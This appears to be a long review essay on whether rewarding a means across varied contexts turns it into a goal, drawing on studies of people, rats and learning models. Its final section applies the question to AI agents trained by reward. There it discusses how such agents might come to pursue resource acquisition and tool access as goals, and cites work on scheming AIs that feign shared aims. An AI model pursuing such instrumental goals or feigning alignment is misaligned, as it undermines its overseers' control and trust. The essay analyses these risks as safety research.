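In *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value*, Stähler, Bieleke and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 62 young adults to eight weeks of hard jumping exercises three times a week or to their normal routine. Before and after the eight weeks, everyone cycled at three set intensities and rated how much they liked exerting themselves, then cycled for ten minutes as hard as they chose. The training changed neither the ratings nor the effort people chose, and it didn't improve overall fitness.

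This result suggests that frequent effort is not enough to make people like effort, and that any effect of the training does not easily carry over from jumping to cycling. It does not directly refute Eisenberger, because the training didn't attach a reward to jumping hard. Stähler and colleagues contrast this result with an earlier study in which inactive people did three months of light exercise, after which effort weighed less in their decisions.

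People's taste for effort also seems to be narrower than a general love of hard work. Wolff (2024, *On the specifics of valuing effort*) found that pupils who valued mental effort tended to be less bored in mathematics, and pupils who valued physical effort less bored in sports. Valuing physical effort went with better grades in sports but not in mathematics. Eisenberger's theory allows for this, because he expected effort on one task to transfer better to tasks that need the same kind of effort. But this specificity limits how far a taste for hard sums could develop into a taste for effort in general.

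### Minutes of training and years of reward

Most of the experiments with people lasted less than an hour, but the claim about varied settings concerns what people learn over years. Clay and colleagues suspect that a lasting change takes much longer than their training. In the laboratory, students whose pay followed effort reported slightly stronger motivation to achieve, but this difference did not appear in the online experiments that measured it.

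An effect this quick may not be new learning. In *Breaking Procrastination Down*, people who got rewarding feedback as they finished parts of a task found their effort more rewarding but did not report working harder. The proposed explanation is that the feedback revived associations between effort and reward that people had built up long before. If so, a short experiment can show that adults already attach some value to effort, but not how they came to value it or whether the variety of their past rewards played a part.

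For longer periods, Eisenberger cites questionnaires and case studies of employees who worked exceptionally hard. These suggested that nearly all of the employees had grown up in homes or other settings where adults used strong rewards to encourage hard work in a variety of tasks. But hard-working adults may remember their childhoods selectively, and parents who reward hard work probably also set an example of it. An experiment would have to assign the rewards, and nobody can do that for a whole childhood.

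### Allport's sailor and Kruglanski's fusion

Gordon Allport, an American personality psychologist, gave the best-known account of means turning into ends in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then operate independently of them. One of his examples is a man who went to sea to earn a living, has since become a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. Another is a miser who keeps saving money that he will never spend.

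Allport's idea predicts that a means can outlive its original purpose, but it doesn't make variety of settings the cause. The sailor loves one setting, the sea. The idea also doesn't predict which means will become independent, and many people give up a job without missing it. It is also hard to be sure that the old purpose was the only one. The former sailor may miss the company or the freedom, in which case the sea is still a means to something he wants.

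Arie Kruglanski, who argues that goals drive habits, has a more exact theory. In *A Structural Model of Intrinsic Motivation* (2018), he and his colleagues define an activity as intrinsically motivated when people experience it as its own end because it has fused with its goal in their minds. They propose that fusion is stronger when the activity and goal repeatedly occur together, when the activity has few links to other goals and the goal few links to other activities, when the two resemble each other, and when the goal follows immediately. Someone who seldom relaxes except by walking on the beach may come to experience the walking as the relaxation.

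Whether fusion theory supports the claim about variety depends on whether the setting or the goal varies. If a person walks on many beaches and always relaxes, each walk pairs the same activity with the same goal again, and changing beaches does not weaken the fusion. If she walks to relax, to lose weight, to meet friends and to get to work, walking is linked to four goals, and the theory predicts that it will fuse less with each of them. A means that is useful for almost everything, such as money or information, is therefore unlikely to fuse with any one goal.

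Eisenberger's theory predicts the opposite, because effort that earns food, praise and money is still paired with reward each time. An experiment could test the two theories against each other by giving people a means that serves either one goal or many, with the same number of successes, and then making all the goals worthless. It would also help to know whether an activity that has fused with a goal, as Kruglanski describes, keeps its appeal when people stop caring about the goal. If the walker loses interest in walking as soon as she no longer needs to relax, its appeal came from the goal and walking never became an end in itself.

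### Goals that people infer from their habits

A person may also acquire a goal without any reward. Wood and Neal propose that people infer what they want from their habits. For example, a man who started walking home through a park because of roadworks on his usual street, and has done so for two years, may conclude that he cares about fresh air. He may then open a window at work or choose a flat near a wood.

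Ouellette and Wood explain why this could happen. When nothing obvious forces people to repeat an action, they tend to assume that they meant to do it. They then intend to continue, partly because they like their intentions to match their behaviour. This doesn't happen when they are trying to break a bad habit. The explanation fits the finding that runners with the strongest habits were the most convinced that goals motivated their running.

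Wood and Neal's proposal suggests that new goals can come from repeating an action in a stable context. People can repeat the action there without deciding on it, and then have to guess why they did it. Variety is not the cause here either, and may even get in the way, because someone who has to work out each day how to get home in a strange town already knows why she took a particular street.

It is uncertain how much these inferred goals affect behavior. If the man says he loves fresh air but takes the bus as soon as the park closes, his belief is only an explanation he has given himself. If he looks for another green route, he has a goal that his habit helped to create. The runners' answers can't be used to tell these cases apart, since they show only what the runners believed.

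Ouellette and Wood also give a reason to distrust how people describe their goals. As people practise something in a constant setting, they stop thinking about the details and describe the action by its purpose. A child learning to use the telephone intends to hold the receiver close to her ear, while an adult who hears it ring intends to find out who is calling. In a difficult or unpredictable setting, even practised people still have to think about the details.

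An adult who talks about broad aims may therefore have done the same thing in the same place a thousand times. If experienced workers described their work as "solving problems" and beginners described it as "filling in the form", this would not show that working in many settings had made the experienced workers love solving problems. The purpose may have been there all along and just become easier to see. People gain a new goal only when they come to want something for its own sake, not when they describe it more generally.

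### What a better test would need

The rat experiments are good evidence that rewarded effort in one task leaves animals readier to work in another, and the experiment with mixed problems suggests that variety widens this readiness. The evidence that people come to want effort for itself is weaker, because it depends mostly on small differences in unpaid choices made minutes after training on a single kind of task. None of these experiments both varied the training and offered a free choice without reward. Rewarding a means across varied tasks may well turn it into a goal for some people, but this is not established, and the research on habits and intentions is not evidence for it.

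A better test could combine the two designs. One group would be paid for hard work on one kind of task. A second group would earn the same amount for the same quantity of work spread across ten kinds of task, in different rooms and with different experimenters. A third group would have no training. Weeks later, a stranger would offer everyone a choice of easy and hard tasks, with no pay and nobody watching. If the second group chose the hard tasks more often than both other groups, the experimenter could then remove the hard tasks and see whether that group found ways to make the easy ones harder.

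## Where learned value settles when contexts vary

Even without that experiment, learning theory can predict how much value a means should carry into a setting where an agent has never used it. When a means leads to reward, the agent can credit the means, the setting or both. Only the credit given to the means carries over to new settings, as a context-free cached value.

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how animals divide credit among several signals. It works like the update rule for a single cached value, except that all the signals present share one prediction and therefore one error.

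### Dividing the credit

As an invented example, suppose a traveller buys newspapers in different cafés, and each purchase brings a reward of 1, which is learning the news. Buying the paper has a weight w, and each café has a weight c of its own. All the weights start at zero. Her prediction is the sum of the two weights that apply, and each purchase changes both by the same amount:

predicted reward = w + c

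change in w = change in c = learning rate × (reward − w − c)

With a learning rate of 0.2, the first purchase raises the weights of the paper and the first café to 0.2 each. If she goes back to that café, she predicts 0.4, the error is 0.6, and both weights rise to 0.32. If she goes to a second café instead, she predicts only 0.2, because the new café has no weight yet. The error is then 0.8, and this larger error raises the paper's weight further, to 0.36.

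To find where the weights end up, note that each purchase adds as much to w as it adds to the café where it happens. Since everything started at zero, w always equals the sum of the café weights. Learning stops when the prediction is right in every café, so that w + c = 1 and each café has the weight 1 − w. With N cafés,

w = N × (1 − w), so w = N / (N + 1)

The paper therefore ends with a weight w of 0.5 after training in one café, 0.8 after four and 0.9 after nine. A café she has never visited has a weight of zero, so the reward she predicts there is also w. The final weights don't depend on whether she visits the cafés equally often, as long as she keeps visiting each of them.

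A real café has more than one feature that could acquire some of the learned value. If each café has m features of its own, such as its smell, its barista and its street, the same reasoning gives the paper a weight of w = N / (N + m). With four such features, the paper's weight is only 0.2 after one café and 0.69 after nine.

Suppose a colleague comes along on every trip. The colleague's weight changes whenever the paper's does, so the two stay equal. Each ends at N / (2N + 1), which is below a half however many cafés they visit. If the colleague then stays at home, the traveller expects less than half the usual reward from a new café. For the woman who takes the car everywhere, the wish to get somewhere can likewise receive part of the credit.

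All this assumes that the agent treats the café and the purchase as separate things. An agent that stored one value for each combination of situation and action would start from zero in every new café, however many others it had visited. In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman describe a task in which players begin each round at one of two starting points, both of which lead to the same two places, where the players collect points. After a good result from one starting point, a player who plans applies it to both, while a player who stores a separate value for each learns nothing about the other.

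### When the setting also predicts reward

The paper's value can also differ between cafés. Suppose it brings news in one café but nothing in a second, where the papers are always a week old. Once learning settles, w + c must equal 1 in the first café and 0 in the second, so the cafés' weights are 1 − w and −w. The paper's weight still equals their sum, so w = 1 − 2w, which gives w = 1/3. The first café ends with a weight of 2/3 and the second with −1/3.

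More generally, a means that pays off in R of N settings ends with a weight of R / (N + 1). When N is large, this is close to the share of settings in which the means pays off.

Credit can also move to the means when the context doesn't vary. Suppose the traveller knows just one café, but often sits there without buying a paper and learns nothing. These visits push the café's weight to zero, so the paper's weight has to rise to 1 to predict the reward correctly.

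| How the means pays off | Weight on the means | Weight on the setting |
|---|---|---|
| In one setting | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| In four settings | 0.8 | 0.2 each |
| In nine settings | 0.9 | 0.1 each |
| In one setting but not in a second | 1/3 | 2/3 and −1/3 |
| In one setting, which the agent also meets alone without reward | 1 | 0 |

Where learned value settles depends on how well the agent's experience separates the effect of the means from the effect of the setting. An agent that always encounters the two together cannot tell which one brings the reward, so it splits the credit between them. An agent finds out at once if it encounters the setting without the means, and gradually if it uses the means in many settings.

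The same calculation works with goals in place of cafés, because the agent's current goal is also part of its situation. A means that helps with nine goals out of ten ends with a weight of 9/11, or about 0.82, so the agent would expect it to help with an eleventh goal too. The one goal it doesn't help with gets a weight of −0.82, which cancels the prediction for that goal. Under this rule, an all-purpose means such as information gains more value of its own than a specialised one, which agrees with Eisenberger's theory and conflicts with Kruglanski's idea of fusion.

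Learned values can also serve existing goals without turning the means into a new goal. *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum* (2020) presents a model of the brain that receives the current goal as part of its input. One component learns which plans suit which goals without working out what those plans would lead to. With ten situations and four goals, this component learned slowly but chose suitable plans more often than chance.

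Value that an agent has learned in many places is also hard to unlearn in one. After four good cafés, the traveller's paper has a weight of 0.8. The papers in a fifth café contain only advertisements, so her prediction there falls from 0.8 to 0. The weights of the paper and the café each fall by 0.4. This leaves the paper with 0.4, so she still expects some value from a paper in a sixth café. If she had known only one café and its papers had started to contain only advertisements, both weights would have fallen from 0.5 to 0, and she would expect nothing from a paper in any café.

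This resembles the return of extinguished responses in Bouton's rats. But Rescorla and Wagner's rule is only a rough guide to real learning, because it can't explain many experimental results. It also doesn't predict whether the agent will treat the means as a goal.

### Value on an action and value on a state

The weight's effect on behaviour depends on what the agent has attached it to. If it is attached to the action of buying a paper, the traveller leans towards buying papers in every café she enters, which is a general response tendency rather than a goal.

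The stored value could instead attach to a state, such as knowing the day's news. If she can plan, that value then works as a goal, because her planning aims at that state and stops there. This can happen without her ever deciding to value the news for its own sake.

*Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (Cushman and Morris, 2015) provides evidence that people attach stored values to goals. Cushman and Morris started from the problem that a person has far too many possible goals to evaluate each one. In describing this work, Kool and colleagues give the example of a journalist who covers different events every day but has recurring goals, such as finding out what has happened, getting interviews and writing a draft. She can choose the goal of getting interviews because it has worked well before, but she has to plan how to get them, since reaching the president is very different from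 reaching a political dissident.

In one experiment, a computer offered players two actions at a time from a set of four. Two of the four usually led to a blue state and the other two to a red one, but all four had the same small chance of leading to a green state instead. In the revealing rounds, a player chose, say, action 1, which usually led to blue, but landed on green by chance and won a reward. The computer later offered action 3, which also usually led to blue.

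In several experiments, the earlier reward affected whether players chose action 3. A planner would have no reason to favour action 3, because every action is equally likely to lead to green. A player relying on a stored value for action 1 would have no reason either, because action 3 is a different action. The value seems to have attached to the goal the two actions shared, reaching blue.

This is good evidence that people can store a value for something more abstract than a response, though players may have come to treat actions 1 and 3 as versions of the same action because they led to the same place. The result also doesn't show that players came to value reaching blue for its own sake, since the game still paid when they chose.

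A goal with a stored value can also persist for a while after a better one appears. *Building momentum* (2025) models a game with three goals, in which a player decides each round whether to stay with the current one. The probability of staying is

1 / (1 + exp(−c − k − β × A))

where A is the stored value of the current goal minus that of its best rival, c is the cost of switching, k is the player's leaning towards this particular goal, and β sets how strongly the values count. To take invented numbers, let β be 5, k be 0 and the current goal be slightly worse than its rival, with A at −0.1. Without a switching cost the player stays 38% of the time, and with a cost of 1 the figure rises to 62%. An observer could mistake this persistence for a love of the goal.

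### Planning that stops at a stored value

If people plan only a few steps ahead, the state at the edge of their planning should act as a goal. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) tested this idea, which they call "plan-until-habit", in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*. A plan-until-habit agent adds up the rewards it expects over the next k steps, plus the cached value of the state where those steps end. It relies entirely on cached values when k is zero and plans everything when k is large enough.

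In their task, a first choice led to one of two middle states, and a second choice led from there to one of four final states. Only one final state held a reward at a time, and the reward moved after about five rounds. Each choice led to its usual result 70% of the time and a rare one the other 30%. One group of 15 people had two seconds for each response, and another group of 15 had 0.7 seconds.

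The strategies differ in what a player does after winning. A player who plans all the way aims for the same final state. She repeats her first choice if both results were usual or both were rare, and switches if only one was rare, because the other first choice is then more likely to lead there. A player who plans one step aims for the middle state she passed through, so she repeats her first choice whenever its result was usual. A player who relies only on cached values repeats the first choice in every case.

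In both groups, a mixture of full planning and one-step planning explained the first choices best, and including pure reliance on cached values did not improve the explanation. Hurried players showed less full planning after both wins (p = 0.011) and losses (p = 0.027), and more one-step planning after wins (p = 0.034) but not after losses (p = 0.9). The groups were small, and the players with more time showed only weak signs of one-step planning after a win, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

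The middle states never gave any reward. As Keramati and colleagues point out, players who stopped planning at them without using a stored value would have been indifferent between the two first choices, since both led to zero reward. They weren't indifferent, so the middle states must have acquired value as a means to reward, and the players steered towards them as they would towards a goal.

However, this value was short-lived. When Keramati and colleagues fitted their model to the hurried players, the learning rate for cached values was about 0.55. At that rate, a middle state with a value of 1 falls to 0.45 after one visit without reward and to 0.20 after two. A player who steers towards a state only while it has recently led to reward is still using it as a means. It would look more like an end in itself if its stored value fell slowly, or if the player rarely learned that it no longer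 led to reward.

Keramati and colleagues also note that Cushman and Morris's theory doesn't fit their data. If a win simply strengthened whichever goal the player had been aiming for, she would repeat her first choice after every win, however she had reached it. The two theories might apply to different tasks. Kool and colleagues leave open whether people use several such strategies at once or choose between them depending on the situation.

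An agent can also correct a stored value without acting on it and being disappointed. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment by Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014) in which people first learned that action A was better than action B at the start of a small game. They then played only the later stage and learned that the place A led to gave a smaller reward than the place B led to. When they returned to the start, they shifted towards B. A distracting task during the later-stage learning reduced the shift, and a short rest before the final choice increased it. Gershman and colleagues had predicted this from a theory in which people imagine sequences of events and use them to update their cached values. Someone who has time to think through the consequences of a means may therefore stop valuing it sooner than the update rule alone would suggest.

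People also seem to plan more when it is worth the effort. In another experiment that Kool and colleagues describe, multiplying the stakes by five made people plan more in a game where planning earned more, but not in one where it earned nothing extra. They predict that higher stakes would also make people rely less on stored values when choosing goals. If so, people are most likely to treat a means as an end in everyday decisions, where little depends on any single choice.

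### Options that come to mind

Stored value can also influence a choice before any planning starts. Most decisions have too many options to consider them all, so people consider only the few that come to mind. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose that the options with the highest general value, averaged over past contexts, come to mind first, and that people then use planning to choose among them. This general value corresponds closely to w in the traveller's example.

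They first ran a simulation to show why this would be useful. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Working out what one action is worth in the present context takes one unit, and performing an action takes 25. If the agent evaluates every action, it can choose the best one but has time to act only once. If it evaluates none and relies on general value, it can act 41 times but often chooses badly. Whenever general value was an imperfect guide to the present context, the agent did best by evaluating between 2 and 12 actions.

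Morris and colleagues separated general value from present value by asking people to imagine choosing dinner on the day they had dental surgery, when they had to avoid seeds, moist food and anything that needed much chewing. After choosing a meal, the 185 people in the analysis listed every food they had thought of and rated how much they liked each one in general and how well it suited the restrictions. Of these foods, 66% were above the middle of the scale for general liking and 13% were below it, while 49% were above the middle for suitability and 33% were below it. Of the meals people chose, 85% were above the middle for suitability and only 3% were below it.

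In a further study, Morris and colleagues also asked how often people ate each food, since people may have listed their favourites simply because they ate them most often. General liking predicted what came to mind about three times as strongly as frequency did (standardised weights of 0.34 and 0.12). People gave these ratings after the decision, though, and a food may seem more likeable because it has just come to mind.

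In the next experiments, people learned new values by repeatedly choosing between months of the year, each randomly assigned a value from 1 to 12 points. Morris and colleagues then asked them to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet, and told them that the old points no longer mattered. Months worth more points still came to mind more often. In the first of these studies, each extra point raised the odds of a month coming to mind by about 3%, so the odds were roughly 40% higher for the best month than for the worst. The points had no detectable effect on which of the remembered months people finally chose.

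The effect appeared again in two more studies, though the evidence in each was only just significant. In a larger study that analyzed 1,787 people, it appeared when the months had earned points but not when they had lost points. Months at either extreme came to mind more often than those in the middle, which suggests that people remember whatever stands out. Value is therefore one of several influences on what comes to mind, and its influence was weak in this task.

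Another study asked people to name the dinner they would least want. Foods they liked came to mind during this task over six times as often as disliked foods did when people were naming the dinner they would most want. If people had been using liking as a filter, they could have reversed it to answer the question about the least wanted dinner. A stored value can thus keep bringing an option to mind even when the person is looking for the opposite.

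None of this turns an option into a goal. People can think of steak after dental surgery without eating it, and most people rejected the unsuitable foods once they thought about them. But people can only choose options they think of, so they have more chances to choose the ones that always come to mind. Someone whose work has rewarded gathering information in hundreds of projects may think of it first in the next one, and do it whenever the project's purpose is too vague to rule it out.

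### Habits without stored value

The explanation so far has assumed that behaviour depends on an estimate of expected reward. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues doubt that habits need one. In their model, a habit system strengthens whatever action the agent takes in a situation, regardless of how it turns out. A goal-directed system learns values and can overrule the habit system. The habit system also learns from actions the goal-directed system chose, so a deliberate choice becomes a habit if repeated often enough.

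They illustrate this with a simulation in which action A pays off half of the time and action B never does. After 1,000 rounds the odds swap. The goal-directed system soon values B more, but the habit system keeps favouring A until the agent has been choosing B consistently, long after the swap. The agent is slow to change because of its past choices, not because of an outdated stored value for A.

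Miller and colleagues place both cached values and planning in the goal-directed system. One reason is that brain studies trace both kinds of value to largely the same regions, while damage to different regions affects habits and goal-directed action separately. They also note that people made fewer slips of action after researchers lowered their dopamine, and that patients with Parkinson's disease learned habits relatively well. Wood, Mazar and Neal cite conflicting evidence, so studies of Parkinson's don't clearly favour either account.

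If habits have no value attached, varied practice can at most spread a response to more contexts, as it did for the woman with the car. It would not give any state a stored value that planning could use as a goal. A new goal would have to come from the goal-directed system, which can attach cached values to states. The experiments on what comes to mind support this division, because value affected people's thoughts more than frequency did. But they didn't measure actions, and repetition may matter more for what people do without thinking.

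Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, explain why an agent might have a habit system at all. Their agent consists of two neural networks that receive the same information. One produces a default policy, which is a simple rule for what to do in each situation. The other controls what the agent does and can depart from the default. Training maximises

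reward − λ × (complexity of the default + departure from the default)

where λ sets how much simplicity counts. The second penalty makes it costly to override a strong default. For example, if the default turns left 90% of the time and the control network is certain that the agent should turn right, the departure costs ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. If the default were undecided, the cost would be ln(1/0.5), or about 0.7. The agent therefore needs a larger reward to act against a well-practised response.

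In one simulation, a cue indicated which of two places the agent had to reach, and one place came up more often than the other. The default network learned to ignore the cue. When Moskovitz and colleagues removed the control network, the agent always went to the more frequent place, even when the cue indicated the other. They compare this with patients with frontal brain damage who head for familiar destinations instead of the one they were told to find.

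Moskovitz and colleagues call the default a habit, but its behaviour partly resembles pursuing a goal. An agent that heads for the same place from different starting points would seem to want to get there, even though it has only learned a good move for each position and has no representation of what the place is good for. A new obstacle would be a better test of whether it has a goal than a new starting point, because the default has no learned move for getting round an obstacle that wasn't there during learning.

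The compression also changes the effect of varied training. When one destination is much more common than the others, the default can ignore the cue and go there. When many destinations are equally common, always going to the same one would usually be wrong, so a simple default would probably keep only the moves that help reach most of them, such as heading for the doorway between two rooms. In another simulation, an agent trained this way learned to reach new places in the same grid faster than one that wasn't.

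A default of this type and a state with a high stored value could both lead an agent to the doorway on its way to almost anywhere, but they would change for different reasons. If the doorway stopped leading anywhere useful, the stored value would fall as the agent got worse results than it expected or thought through the consequences. The default would change only after the control network had repeatedly sent the agent another way.

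## The argument that broad training gives AI agents goals and not habits

When developers train AI agents by reward on thousands of different tasks, a few means help with most of them, such as looking things up, checking work and keeping access to tools. Several writers on AI safety expect such training to give agents goals and not just habits. Put together, their arguments make a case that some of these goals will be means:

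1. Training by reward strengthens whatever computations led to reward, including those that pursue useful means.
2. Broad training rewards the same means, such as gathering information or keeping access to tools, in many contexts.
3. When contexts vary, the learned tendency attaches to the means instead of to any one context.
4. In an agent that plans, a tendency attached to the means itself acts as a goal.

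If all four claims are true, a broadly trained agent will pursue some means even where they serve no further goal. None of the writers makes the whole argument in this form, and they disagree about parts of it.

### What reward strengthens

The idea that reward strengthens whatever led to it is central to shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed to explain how human values form. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a researcher, describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making". The theory calls these influences shards. When a person sees a friend smile, for example, the brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that came before, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. The person becomes more inclined to tell jokes, even though the joke was only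 a means to the smile.

Engineers can train a neural network on the same principle without giving it any estimate of how good an action is. They let the agent attempt a task many times, score the attempts, and adjust the network so that choices from the better attempts become more likely. Such an agent may hold no cached values at all, including for means, which looks like a serious objection.

To see what this training does store, suppose an agent checks a document before answering with probability p, and training can change only this probability. Under the simplest method of this type, the log-odds of checking, ln(p / (1 − p)), change on average by

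learning rate × p × (1 − p) × (success rate with the check − success rate without it)

Suppose the agent succeeds in 70% of attempts when it checks and 50% when it doesn't. If it checks half of the time, the change is 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.05 times the learning rate. If it checks 99% of the time, the change is only about 0.002 times the learning rate.

On average, training strengthens a step only if it makes success more likely. A pointless step comes before some successes and some failures, so the updates that strengthen and weaken it cancel out over many attempts.

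Under the formula, a means can also outlast its usefulness. On tasks where checking makes no difference, the bracket is zero, so training neither increases nor reduces checking. The traveller's newspaper lost value in the café with old papers because she predicted news and got none, but the agent in this example makes no prediction that a useless check could contradict. Checking declines on those tasks only if it lowers the reward, for example because the developers reward shorter attempts.

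Some training methods produce a value estimate. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, assume that developers of very capable systems will train one output of a network to choose actions and another to estimate how well things are going. The second output helps train the first, but only the first chooses actions. With or without a value estimate, training makes the agent more likely to use the means.

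### The means that broad training rewards

Of these means, gathering information has the best evidence behind it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, gave language models a simulated computer with tools for running commands, editing files and declaring a task finished. They rewarded the models only for the final result. The training tasks were general ones based on background documents. The researchers stored these documents as files on the computer instead of including them in the prompt (the instructions a model starts from), so a model had to look for information before it could answer. The training improved results in subjects from mathematics to biomedicine, and it also helped when the models worked without the computer.

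Strong models already used the computer in many ways without this training. One model, asked to predict the properties of chemicals from their names alone, installed a program that converts names into molecular structures. Another, asked to write three sentences with exactly the same number of characters, wrote a script to count them. Looking things up, getting a tool and checking an answer are different means that all help with tasks that have little else in common.

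Developers also aim for this kind of transfer. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, begins its agent training with about 2,000 tasks selected from 10,000, which cover 1,000 artificial environments. The tasks are meant to build a "broad, transferable habit" of planning several steps, calling tools, reading the results and recovering from errors. This would be an odd habit in the psychological sense, because a habit in that sense depends on its context.

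A thousand training environments may be less varied than they sound. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that developers typically train language agents in a narrow set of fixed environments, and that the agents' performance often collapses when the rules change. Artificial environments from a single source are also likely to resemble each other in ways that real workplaces don't.

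There is weaker evidence that training teaches agents to keep access to their tools. In the training that Cheng and colleagues describe, the agent has its tools from start to finish, so it can't earn reward by holding on to them. For reward to teach this, an agent would need tasks where it could gain or lose a tool and where this affected its success. Ngo and colleagues similarly argue that many real-world tasks require an agent to acquire resources, which could consistently reinforce acquiring resources as a goal. This seems likely for an agent that learns to run a business, and much less so for one that learns to fix faults in software. Predicting which means an agent might come to pursue would therefore require looking at its training tasks, since a means can be useful for almost any goal without having earned any reward in training.

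### From contexts to means

In the café example, variety moved credit from the cafés to the newspaper. Variety has the same effect on an agent that stores only tendencies and no values. Suppose the agent's log-odds of checking are the sum of a general part and a part specific to the kind of task, and every update changes both parts equally. If the agent checked 5% of the time before training and 95% of the time afterwards on each kind of task it trained on, it would check 50% of the time on a new kind after training on one kind, and 91% after training on nine.

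Ngo and colleagues expect broad tendencies for a different reason. They think large networks learn general concepts, and that agents' goals will be stated in terms of those concepts. They give the example of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that also followed them in French. They add that training may favour goals with fewer restrictions, because "follow instructions" can be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English".

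A large network may not need the simpler rule, however, because it has room for thousands of separate ones, such as searching the files when the task is about a legal contract and running the tests when it is about software. Richard Ngo himself gives a reason to expect this in his essay *Value systematization*, which defines the term as a process in which an agent comes to represent its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo expects AI systems to do this less than people do, because a brain has much tighter limits on size and data than an artificial network and so needs simplicity more.

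Some evidence also suggests that what agents learn can stay tied to their training tasks. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which, as training continued, agents' scores rose on the environments they trained on but fell on others. These results resemble those for the rats with long practice in one chamber.

But those results come from training on a few kinds of task, and the case for a shared rule doesn't depend on the network running out of capacity for separate ones. Every attempt at any task updates a general rule, but only work on contracts updates a rule for contracts. With a thousand kinds of task, the general rule is updated a thousand times as often as any special one. The special rules would be favored only if the network had no general concept of looking something up for training to act on, and a language model that has read much of the internet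 almost certainly has one.

A rule that covers every training task may still depend on something that all those tasks shared. For an AI agent, this could be a command line, a format for tool calls or a standard opening to the prompt. Varying the topics of the tasks would not remove this dependence if the interface stayed the same. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) found that a readiness to investigate surprising information did not carry over well between two kinds of computer task.

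Another objection is that people usually tell an AI agent what its task is in the prompt, so the agent can learn to gather information when the task calls for it. Gathering information would then remain a means to the task, however many tasks the agent trained on, just as a carpenter can use a hammer on every job without using it outside work.

This is the best reason to doubt the argument, and it probably holds for many agents most of the time, but it depends on the training tasks. If gathering information helps with every task, then "gather information" and "gather information when it serves the task" lead to the same behaviour, and reward can't favour either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls such a training environment ambiguous, and proves that training in one may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere while keeping all its skills. In the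 simplest cases, an experimenter can see which rule the agent has learned. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, agents first learn to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then have to choose between two objects.

If training includes a few tasks on which gathering information only wastes time, the agent can learn those tasks as exceptions. Ngo and colleagues expect agents to learn the goals that match reward most consistently, along with narrow exceptions for the few cases where they don't match. But an exception learned for one of these tasks doesn't cover a new one. The agent would need many such tasks, of different kinds, before it could learn that gathering information wastes time when the information doesn't affect the result.

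The prompt also doesn't completely control a language model's behavior. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a useless key, with no door to open, still influenced where an agent went in a grid.

### When a tendency becomes a goal

Even if training leaves an agent with a tendency to gather information on every kind of task, that tendency need not be a goal. The agent might run the same search at the start of every task, just as the woman with the car drives to every destination, and do nothing else if the search fails. Engländer and colleagues give some reason to think that current agents are partly like this. They placed complete solutions to tasks where agents would come across them, and the agents usually saw the solutions but carried on without using them. An agent whose goal was to be well informed would presumably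 have examined them.

Ngo and colleagues separate the two cases by defining an agent as planning towards a goal if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured outcome. Their example is PlaNet, an agent that learns one model of how its actions change the world and another of how much reward each situation brings. Before acting, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, estimates the reward, and uses the best ones to generate better sequences. If such an agent's reward model gave a high score to having information, the agent would look for information by whatever route its model of the world suggested.

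They add in a note that the definition doesn't distinguish goals an agent pursues for their own sake from those it pursues as a means. They say that "consistently", read strictly, would require the agent to pursue the outcome even when it isn't useful for anything else. This is the same test as taking away the share trader's reason for reading the news.

Unlike PlaNet, most language-model agents have no separate reward model. Ngo and colleagues argue that a single network could still learn to represent outcomes, predictions and plans. They cite several experiments in which networks learned some of these elements without being designed to, but consider it an open question how far existing networks plan this way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* cites a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showing that an agent must learn what causes what in its environment to be capable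 across a wide range of changes to it. Broad training therefore gives an agent the knowledge that planning needs, although an agent can have this knowledge and still act from routine.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. A clean agent keeps its goal separate from its general problem-solving machinery, so the same machinery could serve a different goal equally well. A messy agent runs on a tangle of local rules, impulses and desires, and it is unclear exactly which of these are ends, means or skills. Carlsmith thinks people are somewhere in between. They can work out how to do unfamiliar tasks, but they also follow rules such as "honesty is the best policy" without calculating whether honesty will benefit them.

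Carlsmith expects training in varied environments to push agents towards clean goal-directedness, in which they reason explicitly about means and ends, because such reasoning is more useful to an agent that has to adapt to many environments. A trader who knows the rules of thumb for the bond market may do better there than one who reasons about every trade, but the same rules would work badly in a cryptocurrency market.

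If Carlsmith is right, variety supports only part of the argument. An agent that reasons explicitly about means and ends doesn't need to value the means, because it can work out on each task whether they would help. If gathering information served no purpose on a task, the agent would notice and stop gathering it. Variety would then make the agent more flexible without turning its means into goals, much as varied contexts seem to keep people's behaviour guided by their existing goals.

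Reasoning takes time, however, so an agent under pressure to work quickly may do better if it likes the means for their own sake. Carlsmith compares two applicants for a job on a factory farm. One wants the wages to give to animal charities, and the other loves the work. Carlsmith expects the second to do the job better, since pity and disgust would distract the first. He uses the example to question whether an AI that only pretended to share its developers' aims would perform as well as one that did, but it also suggests how reward could favour an agent that likes a means over one that has to work out that the means is useful. The example is rather extreme because the first applicant hates the work, and an agent with no feelings either way about searching a database wouldn't have the same handicap.

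### How contextual values might merge

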